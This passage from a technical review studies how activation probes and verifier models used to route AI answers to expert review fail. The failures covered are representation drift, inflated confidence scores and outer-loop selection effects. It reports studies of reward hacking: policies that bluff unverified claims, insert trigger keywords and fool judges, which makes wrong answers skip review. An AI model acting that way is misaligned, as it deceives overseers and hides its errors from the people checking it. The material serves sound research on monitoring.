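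Farquhar and colleagues stress that an agent with no incentive to change the delicate variable may still change it as a side effect. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons rarely harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but not when handled at random. In their simulated news recommender, users' interests were not stable, because users become more interested in whatever topics they see. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in those interests with little loss of accuracy, but even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

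### How an old probe can fail

Representation drift is a change during training in how a network encodes the same information. It can break a probe in several ways that need different repairs. Suppose a linear probe computes a total for each answer and converts it to a score as before, and answers that score below 0.8 go to an expert. Two right answers have totals of 3 and 2, and two wrong ones have totals of 0 and −1.

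| What training does | Scores of the right answers | Scores of the wrong answers | AUROC of the old probe | Answers sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.27 | 1 | Both wrong ones |
| Raises every total by 3 | 0.998, 0.993 | 0.95, 0.88 | 1 | None |
| Turns the encoding away from the probe's direction | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | All four |
| Gives all four the same activations | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.5 | None |

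If every total rises by 3, the probe still ranks the answers perfectly but no longer catches any errors. A new cutoff of 0.97 would fix this. If the encoding rotates, which can happen without any change in the network's outputs, the old probe becomes useless, but a newly fitted one could still separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If all the activations become the same, no probe can recover the lost information.

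A designer can diagnose a failing probe by comparing it with a newly fitted one on the same labelled answers. If the old probe's AUROC hasn't dropped, the problem is the cutoff. If only the new probe ranks the answers well, the direction has moved. If both rank them badly, training has removed the information or changed it into a form that a linear probe can't decode.

### How far the encoding moves

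The probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that fell to near chance within 1,500 steps failed because the network still held the information they read but encoded it differently. Researchers ran the same texts through the network before and after the extra training and fitted an affine map, which multiplies each new activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector to bring it close to the old one. The old probes regained their original performance on the mapped activations in all nine cases. A pure rotation restored only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or skewed the encoding.

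The same study includes an example of real information loss. When the researchers trained a network to make its activations match reconstructions of themselves, newly fitted probes lost accuracy too. The network still predicted text as well as before, so no one could have detected the loss from its ordinary performance.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether probes fitted to two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, still worked when applied unchanged after routine updates to the models. The probes detected four properties of prompts, such as harmfulness and the presence of personal data. Storing the models' weights in fewer bits lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning through small added matrices did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 0.70 in about one case in seven.

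The purpose of an update was a poor predictor of which probes would fail. Fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal-related probe fairly stable, while probes for personal data failed most often overall. In a small extra test, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes applied to the model's response and by 0.03 for those applied to the prompt. Confidence probes may therefore be more vulnerable to updates than most of Duan's, because they work best when applied after the answer.

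Duan did not test reinforcement learning, and studies that did found very different amounts of movement. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by policy gradient on school mathematics. A linear probe fitted to either model distinguished 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, but the two probes' directions had a cosine of only about 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees. With 1,024 numbers in each vector and only 400 examples, many directions would separate the groups perfectly, so two fitted probes could differ by chance. However, Nabi got nearly the same cosine from the difference between the two groups' average activations, which doesn't require choosing among those directions. The distinction was easy, since a classifier using only the words reached 0.991.

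*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) had excluded reinforcement learning for the opposite reason. In a preliminary run, the activations of models trained that way had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with the originals, and the old probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. A designer can't assume either result in advance.

Tsatsos gives a formula for the expected effect of a rotation on a probe. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe retains a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.76, like the one that read EF-8B's forecasts, a turn of 35 degrees would reduce it to about 0.72 and one of 63 degrees to about 0.62. A probe that starts near 1 would lose much less, so drift that barely changes the excellent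 scores in many probe studies would seriously harm a typical confidence probe.

In the main experiment, Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one distilled from a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The distilled models kept more of the separation than the formula predicts, possibly because part of the movement was at right angles to what the probe reads. At the default cutoff, however, the probes flagged more of the prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, with rates of 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

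*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a seven-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A probe read which item the prompt had paired with a particular name. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was kept fixed, but only to 0.792 when the researchers refitted it at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The study does not establish whether the other half was lost information or information that had become harder to read linearly.

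### When the model bluffs

The evidence closest to selective review comes from *Honesty Is a Race* by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), because they also rewarded unverified claims. They gave a three-billion-parameter model logic puzzles written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules, and asked whether a goal followed from them. The model could answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a complete list of everything that did follow. It received a reward of b for "derivable" even without a valid proof. For an underivable puzzle, it received a reward of r for "underivable", but only if a checker accepted the list.

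If the model produces an acceptable list with probability p, an honest attempt on an underivable puzzle earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. When pr was well below b, policy-gradient training taught the model to bluff. When pr was only slightly below b, a run could still recover if practice improved the model's lists before bluffing replaced honest attempts. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for better lists. Every control run in which that average started below b collapsed.

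In ten training runs on the easier puzzles, the model ended up calling almost every underivable puzzle derivable. Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to the activations at the end of the puzzle, and it separated the two kinds with 99% accuracy. When they applied the same probe to the ten trained models, its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the model's false answers. Newly fitted probes were at least 97.5% accurate.

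The probe classified a puzzle as derivable if its total was above 0. In the runs that stayed honest, underivable puzzles had average totals between −9 and −18. In the collapsed runs, their averages were between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable puzzles. The averages for the two kinds of puzzle still differed, but both were now above the cutoff. If this probe had been used to choose which claims an expert should check, most of the bluffs would have skipped review, although a higher cutoff would have caught most of them.

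The reward never used the probe's score, so this shift was a side effect of learning to bluff. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by contrast, a fixed probe's scores shifted because training differentiated through it. A likely explanation for the Datalog result is that the activations at the end of a puzzle encode both the truth and the answer the model is about to give. These mostly coincided before training, so a probe fitted then would have picked up both, and its score would rise when the model began to bluff. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, a confidence probe is at particular risk when a policy becomes more willing to commit to doubtful answers.

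### An incentive that returns through selection

Even if training on the task does not reward the policy for inflating its scores, the people who run the training may choose among the resulting models in a way that favours inflated scores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. An ordinary training procedure, the inner loop, may hide an incentive that an outer loop reveals when it selects among learners.

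One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Learner's previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Always defecting therefore averages −0.5 a round, and always cooperating averages 0. The inner loop trained each learner on its current reward alone, so the learner should have learned to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner has responded to an incentive the designer intended to hide. In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict later.

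Learners trained by the inner loop alone almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the inner loop or its reward. This method regularly replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, and they failed more when selection was more frequent.

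Selection can have this effect even when it happens after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward is relatively high and the outer loop copies it, even though cooperating now lowered that reward. Replacing population-based training with a policy-gradient outer loop also produced failures, but only when the outer loop added up rewards over several steps. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time because each learner's successive moves were correlated.

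Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its earlier moves. This reduced failures to near the original level in most settings. It did not work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved click predictions but also made users' interests change faster and further. Farquhar and colleagues later used this simulator in their own recommender test. They applied the path-specific objective to the outer loop by calculating the score for selecting recommenders as if the recommenders had not influenced users' interests.

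A similar outer loop can easily form around selective review. A team might train a policy only against known solutions, save twenty checkpoints or try twenty settings, and keep the one with the fewest outputs sent for review. Better answers lower that number, but so does drift that raises the confidence scores of wrong answers, so the team would unintentionally select for both.

Drift can easily affect this choice more than accuracy does. Suppose the twenty candidates' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each extra point of accuracy lowers the share of answers sent for review by one point. Suppose drift independently changes that share with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the winning candidate will on average send about 10 points fewer answers for review than a typical candidate, but only 1.4 of those points will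 come from better answers. If the team resumes training from the winner and selects again, the effect can build up.

Context swapping would not help, because the drift is in the candidate's own network and would remain in any context. The team could instead compare candidates by their accuracy on randomly audited answers. With 400 audited answers per candidate, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so this method would often miss a real difference of 2 points. But its errors would not favour candidates with inflated scores.

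Krueger and colleagues put very small learners through many rounds of selection, in tests designed to make the hidden incentive easy to exploit. A single choice among finished checkpoints should therefore create less pressure than their results suggest. But the calculation above requires only one round of selection and no learning by the policy.

### Repairing the estimator

Refitting, realignment and a frozen copy deal with different parts of the problem:

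| Remedy | Correctness labels needed | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cutoff or rescaling | Perhaps a few hundred | A shift in all the scores | Worse ranking |
| Realignment | None | A shifted or turned encoding | New text that the old probe overrates |
| Refitting | Often thousands | A changed encoding, and overrated text if the labels cover it | Lost information |
| Frozen copy | None beyond the original ones | Drift, which it prevents | New text that the old probe overrates |

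Realignment uses an affine map like the one in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. To fit the map, the designer runs a set of unlabelled texts through the new model and a saved copy of the starting model. If h_new and h_old are the two models' activation vectors for the same text, the designer chooses a matrix A and a vector c that bring A·h_new + c as close as possible to h_old across all the texts. The old probe then takes A·h_new + c as its input. After the map is fitted, realignment adds only one matrix multiplication per answer.

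Duan tried such label-free maps on 111 probes that fine-tuning had damaged, and the maps repaired every one. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but recovery was often close to complete. The probes for personal data returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the successful maps had captured a real correspondence between the old and new activations. In a separate check on 42 cases, refitting with labels recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan recommends trying realignment first and refitting with labels only the probes that still fail.

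A perfect realignment would give each text the same score it had under the starting model, as a frozen copy does, but without running a second network on every answer. Neither remedy helps when the policy learns a style that the old probe already overrates, as in Countdown. Both also make no use of anything useful the network has learned since. For example, Countdown probes ranked answers better after training on the exact check than before it, and only refitting can capture a gain like that.

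Drift is hard to notice in use because the old probe still produces plausible numbers. One easy check is to score a fixed set of labelled texts with the live network at regular intervals. If their scores change, the encoding has drifted. This check needs no new labels, but it doesn't measure how well the probe handles the policy's latest writing.

### Why refitting needs random audits

The easiest labels to get are the verdicts on outputs that the old estimator flagged, because experts review those anyway. These labels leave out the outputs that the old estimator may have overrated.

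Suppose the policy now writes 500 answers in the plain style and 500 in the assured style. Both kinds are right 60% of the time, but the old probe scores plain answers at 0.6 and assured ones at 0.85, so experts label all 500 plain answers and none of the assured ones. The labels confirm that 0.6 is the right score for a plain answer. A new probe could score assured answers at 0.1 or at 0.99 and fit these labels equally well. The fitting procedure has to extend a pattern from the plain answers to the assured ones, and none of these labels can show whether the pattern holds there.

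Collecting more flagged answers would not help. A random audit of one answer in ten would label about 50 assured answers and find about 20 of them wrong. The estimated accuracy would be 0.6, with a standard error of 0.07, which is enough to show that 0.85 is too high.

The designer can still use the labels from flagged answers if the fit corrects for each answer's chance of being labeled. An answer that was certain to get a label counts once, while one that had a one in ten chance counts ten times, because it stands for ten similar answers. On average, this gives every kind of answer its true share of the data. The correction fails if some kind of answer has no chance of an audit, and it becomes unreliable if that chance is very small. At an audit rate of 1%, the 500 assured answers would yield about five labels, each counting 100 times.

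Under the gradual review rule described earlier, every answer has some chance of being labeled. But an answer scored at 0.99 has only a 1% chance, so the highest scores would still be the hardest to correct. A minimum audit rate for every output prevents this.

A full refit can require thousands of labels, and audits may be too slow to supply them. Realignment or a frozen copy handles drift in the encoding without any labels, so audits are needed only to set the cutoff and the scale. If audited answers show that the old probe no longer ranks the policy's outputs well, rescaling won't be enough and the designer has to refit the probe.

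Old audit labels remain useful because a verdict on an answer stays true after the network changes. The designer can run the old answers through the current network and include them in the new fit. But if the policy's style has changed, its new answers will be unlike the old ones, so the audits have to continue as long as training does.

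## How separate verifiers hold up as the policy improves

Separate weights protect a verifier from drift in the policy's representations, but not from changes in what the policy writes. Rewarding the policy for a high verifier score can favour text that the verifier scores too highly, as can happen with a probe. Even if the score isn't part of the reward, a better policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain are harder to catch.

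Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning that uses the verifier's verdict as the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in such training and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, purely by chance. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Only the difference of 0.7 matters to policy-gradient training. The updates still point the right way but are smaller than with a perfect verifier, for which the difference is 1. In general the difference is

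J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 training favours wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, which they trained to write short Python programs. Unit tests supplied the reward, and the researchers deliberately reversed some of the test results. With exact results, the model scored 0.890 on held-out problems. When they reversed every result for a random 20% of problems, the score stayed within one percentage point of that, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. At 30% the score stayed within about two points, and from 40% upwards it dropped substantially. Reversing results for individual answers instead of whole problems lowered the score more. With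 10% of answers affected, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

A language model's mistakes as a verifier harm the policy more than random mistakes do. When the verifier was a 30-billion-parameter model that predicted test results, rather than a program that ran the tests, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.704. Each score comes from a single run, and the two models differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number.

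### Errors tied to the question

A wrong answer key is a different kind of error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time on the affected questions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that a model trained on wrong reference answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct ones. In a database-query task, real annotators' mistakes lowered performance by 5–12%. Zhu and Kang also showed that the supposedly wrong data used in earlier work contained many right answers, which undermines that work's claim that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers.

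The policy can't turn a wrong answer key into a strategy that works across questions, because it doesn't choose the questions. The damage therefore grows gradually with the number of wrong keys. A verifier that shares the policy's mistakes should have a similar effect, since it accepts a wrong answer only on questions where the policy already gives that answer.

### Errors that training can exploit

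The worst outcomes occur when the policy can get wrong answers accepted by writing in a certain way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such flaws into an exact verifier for sums with decimals and trained two small models against it. One flaw made the verifier accept answers that were only close to right. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all outputs earned the same reward and accuracy stopped improving.

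Another flawed verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen keyword, and its effect on training depended on the keyword. With one keyword, the model learned to put it in front of otherwise sound working. With another, the model also changed how it worked and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the first keyword and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% with the exact verifier. A flaw can reduce accuracy to almost zero even if it causes very few wrong acceptances before training.

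The damage was largely predictable from how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. These two quantities also determined the speed of change in the earlier example of plain and assured styles. A trigger that worked only half the time never became common, because the extra reward was too small. Egashira and colleagues also found that some verifiers that accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer caused a collapse, while accepting them evenly caused only a plateau, even though the even version made more errors. This is probably because an even tolerance keeps the right answer in the middle of the accepted range, whereas an uneven one favours a bias in one direction.

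False rejections did less harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as much as it did with an exact verifier.

### Weak and strong verifiers for open-ended work

A program can't check medical advice, so developers often have a language model check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a panel of three leading models from different developers. Before training, the weak verifier gave credit that a majority of the panel rejected in 10% of its judgments on medical criteria, and the strong verifier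 did so in 5%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that had newly earned the policy credit but that all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Wrongly credited share, medical | Wrongly credited share, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise could occur even if the weak verifier's error rate stayed constant, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, the verifier's mistakes make up a larger share of any new credit it gains. But the answers did get worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The policy's score under the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score under the strong verifier was still rising at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed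 the same growth in wrong credit under the weak verifier. Each setting had only one training run, and the panel consists of models that may miss the same errors as the verifiers.

The kinds of mistakes the verifiers made hardly changed during training. The weak verifier kept accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were only on topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of answers the verifiers already misjudged, so a careful audit before training could have identified the weaknesses but not predicted how much they would grow.

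A strong verifier can't make up for a bad rubric either. After a model was trained with the strong verifier on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred its answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalized errors.

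### Degraded verifiers and an exact reward

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) needed no panel because they chose a task where a program can compute the true score. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. The program identifies exactly which features mattered and lowers the score if the explanation omits a needed feature or cites an irrelevant one.

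The researchers degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained the same starting model against each version. Before training, they measured how often each version gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The starting model's true score was 0.73.

| Verifier used in training | Chance of ranking the worse explanation higher | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
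| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.03 | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Checks for missing features only | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.21 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 |

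Training exploited only the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features, and the model learned to cite more and more of these features. In one run, the verifier that checked only for sufficiency gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact reward averaged 0.871. The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the rewards were equal, so the model learned nothing.

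Verifiers whose scores were too high or too low overall, but whose rankings were nearly right, did little or no harm. One used an outdated set of rules and scored explanations far too low, yet training with it gave true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. Training with a language model as the judge gave a true score of 0.865 in a single run. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overestimated quality did more than twice as much damage as those that underestimated it.

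Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, settings and models. The sufficiency verifier lowered the final score in all ten new runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The drops were smaller than in the original experiment, at 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. One comparison suggests that a more capable policy is better at exploiting a flaw. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini more preparation, which raised its starting score from 0.67 to 0.76, the drop grew from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087.

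### Mistakes that are harder to spot

A verifier can also miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the solutions, even if that model isn't exploiting the verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B judged wrong solutions to mathematics problems, it rejected 68% of those by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to stronger models failing on different problems.

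Nobody had trained these models against the verifier, so the drop can't come from their learning to exploit it. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, which the verifier then accepted. GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed when the solutions came from strong models.

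The drop is large enough to cancel much of a policy's improvement. Suppose a policy answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The verifier accepts every correct answer and sends every answer it rejects to an expert. The policy then improves to 800 correct answers, and the rejection rate for wrong answers falls as it did between Llama and Qwen.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 200 |
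| Wrong answers sent to review | 272 | 34 |
| Wrong answers that skip review | 128 | 166 |
| Share of unreviewed answers that are wrong | 17.6% | 17.2% |

The policy gives half as many wrong answers and the expert has an eighth as much work, but more wrong answers go undetected than before. The total number of wrong answers would have to fall to about 154 just to keep the number undetected at 128. A graded score with a higher threshold could catch more of them, but it would also send more right answers to review.

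This calculation treats two different models as stages of one policy. Gupta and Joshi note that the same decline during training is still largely a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key, because the main evidence comes from comparing finished models, using a verifier that has no key. To find out whether a policy is exploiting the verifier or just making mistakes that are harder to spot, a designer could train a second policy on known solutions, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their exact reward. Harder-to-spot mistakes should appear in both policies, but exploitation should appear only in the policy that the verifier rewards.

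### Updating the verifier along with the policy

The obvious remedy for a fixed verifier that falls behind is to keep training it. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, using a system that learns without known answers. One model, Qwen3-4B, both solves problems and checks solutions. When its sampled answers mostly agree, the majority answer is used as the label to train the checker. When they disagree widely, the checker picks the answer that training will treat as correct.

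Freezing the checker cut accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, from 18.2% to 9.8%. The untrained model scored 7.8%, so freezing the checker eliminated most of the gain from training. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts also fell, from 47.0% to 28.8%. The frozen checker's error rate rose above 0.35 as the policy changed, while an updated checker's error rate fell.

The result is weaker evidence about separate verifiers than it looks. The solver and checker share weights in the full method, so training the checker also trains the solver and may have improved the solutions directly. The training also had no known answers to correct a bad verdict. A frozen verifier doesn't always fail. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their strong verifier fixed throughout, and the share of credit it gave wrongly didn't rise. But a frozen verifier probably needs to be much stronger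 than the policy at the start.

An updated verifier can also still be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on inputs known to fool it. Average wrong acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the runs stopped collapsing. But a new search still found inputs that the updated judge wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### When a falling AUROC is misleading

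A common way to decide when to update a verifier is to watch its AUROC on fresh outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this number can fall because the policy has improved. This happens when a verifier checks one requirement but the audit compares its scores with overall success.

Suppose an answer is right only if both its arithmetic and its facts are right, and a verifier checks the arithmetic perfectly. It ranks every right answer above every answer with an arithmetic slip. It can't separate right answers from those whose only fault is a wrong fact, and such ties count as half. If q is the share of wrong answers whose arithmetic is right, the verifier's AUROC is

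(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q/2.

Suppose the policy now learns arithmetic but no new facts. The table also includes a second verifier, which ranks a right answer above an arithmetic error only 80% of the time but above a factual error 60% of the time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with an arithmetic slip | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong answers with only a factual error | 100 | 100 |
| AUROC of the perfect arithmetic verifier | 0.90 | 0.58 |
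| AUROC of the second verifier | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The perfect verifier would still catch every arithmetic slip, but it appears to have deteriorated badly. Once q exceeds two-thirds, the audit also ranks it below a worse verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński saw this apparent decline on school mathematics problems. As the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the AUROC of a verifier that checked only the answer's format dropped from 0.92 to 0.51, even though it still judged format almost perfectly.

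Retraining a verifier as the policy improves can make the verifier much worse. In another test, models designed programs to analyse heart recordings on a small device, and a verifier checked whether each design fitted the device's limits. The researchers retrained the verifier on the improved policy's designs, labelled by overall success. Its AUROC for predicting whether the starting policy's designs fitted the limits fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for small neural networks and about 0.55 for decision trees. When they used the retrained verifier to screen designs, more of the selected designs broke the limits.

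Even with labels for the right requirement, the AUROC still fell to 0.77 in one of four settings, because the improved policy broke the limits so rarely that the new data contained few violations. Adding an equal number of designs from the starting policy kept the AUROC at 1.00 in every setting. These verifiers were small, and the researchers did not test retraining during reinforcement learning.

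A confidence estimator for selective review should predict overall correctness, so overall verdicts are the right labels. A falling AUROC on fresh outputs means the score has become worse at identifying which answers need an expert, whatever the cause. An estimator refitted only to the policy's latest mistakes may stop recognizing older ones, which could recur when a new kind of question comes up. The refit should therefore include old failures as well as new audits.

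### What carries over to selective review

In most of these experiments, the verifier's score is the reward, so the policy can increase its reward by fooling the verifier. In selective review, the score only determines which answers people check, and an expert's verdict can supply the reward for those answers. Whether training can exploit the verifier then depends on how the unchecked answers are rewarded.

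If answers that skip review earn full marks, as in the opening example, training rewards every wrong answer that skips review, and a collapse like those above is possible. If training leaves these answers out and compares reviewed answers only with each other, skipping review gains nothing, but the mistakes the verifier misses go uncorrected. The earlier scheme of rare audits with large penalties also removes the gain from skipping review, on average. It turns an error that training could have exploited into random noise. Policies tolerate random noise much better, although this noise is larger than any Plesner and colleagues tested.

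Occasional expert verdicts without such a correction protect less. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when the exact verifier was used on every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Which answers experts check also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority answers, in which correct labels for 20% of problems prevented a collapse when researchers targeted the problems, but not when they picked them at random. This favours spending most of an expert's time on low-scoring answers, though random audits are still needed to measure the errors the score misses.

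A verifier that is harmless as a reward can still fail when its scores are compared with a fixed threshold. The verifier with outdated rules did no harm in training because only its ranking of explanations mattered. But by the end of training, it gave scores of about 0.46 and 0.62 to explanations whose true scores were 0.84 and 0.88. With a review threshold of 0.8, it would have sent many good explanations to an expert. The remedy is to reset the threshold, as with a probe whose scores have all shifted.

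Rewarding the policy based on expert verdicts also encourages it to convince the experts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained against a judge that reasons before its verdict came to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as the standard. Polished but wrong answers could fool human reviewers too.

Better incentives don't make a capable policy's remaining mistakes easier to detect. In the example of the improving policy, a team that tracked only the review workload or the policy's accuracy would have seen steady progress, even though the error rate among unreviewed answers hardly changed. By auditing 400 of those answers at random, the team could have estimated their 17% error rate to within about four percentage points.
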